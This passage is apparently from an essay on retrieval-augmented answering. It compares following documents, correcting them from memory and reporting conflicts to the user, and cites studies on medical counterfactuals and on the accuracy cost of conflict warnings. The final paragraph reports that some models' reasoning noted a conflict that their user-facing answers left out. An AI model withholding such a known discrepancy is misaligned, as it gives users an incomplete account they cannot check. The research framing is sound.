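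Following the documents can be dangerous in medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took clinical questions with reports of real trials and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, another medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Nine models mostly drew the conclusion that the altered trials supported, even for substances such as heroin and mustard gas. In one response, a model suggested that a "SIM card" might be an absorbable material. When told to be skeptical, the models chose "uncertain" somewhat more often, but the average increase over the original treatments was below 13 percentage points for every model.

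Correcting the document from memory avoids some of these errors, and it suits general questions about stable, well-known facts when the user wants the truth regardless of its source. But a model with outdated knowledge could "correct" a document that is right. If it doesn't mention the change, someone checking the document won't learn that the answer disagrees with it. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that methods for making models more factual can make them less faithful to their context.

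A model that reports the conflict gives the user both pieces of information. It could reply, "Document 3 gives 1917, but I recall 1887, so please check the date." Luo and colleagues favor this openness because the user may not know that the document is wrong. It suits medicine, law and other work where someone can investigate before acting. *Thomson* (2026), which describes models for legal work, uses *FaithEval*'s missing-evidence and conflicting-document tasks for this reason, but leaves out the counterfactual task, which rewards repeating a false claim.

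When a model answers questions from documents, reporting a conflict seems the best default if the model has a specific reason for doubt. The answer stays tied to the document, and the user can see which part comes from the model's memory. But too many warnings would make a system tiresome, and prompting for them can make ordinary answers worse. When Ming and colleagues added an instruction to report conflicts, accuracy on normal contexts fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

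A developer could add a step to the evidence trace that checks whether anything in the documents or the model's memory contradicts the quoted evidence. The final answer would also have to include a warning about any contradiction. Luo and colleagues found that the reasoning of Gemini and the two open-weight models they tested often mentioned a conflict that was missing from the response shown to the user.
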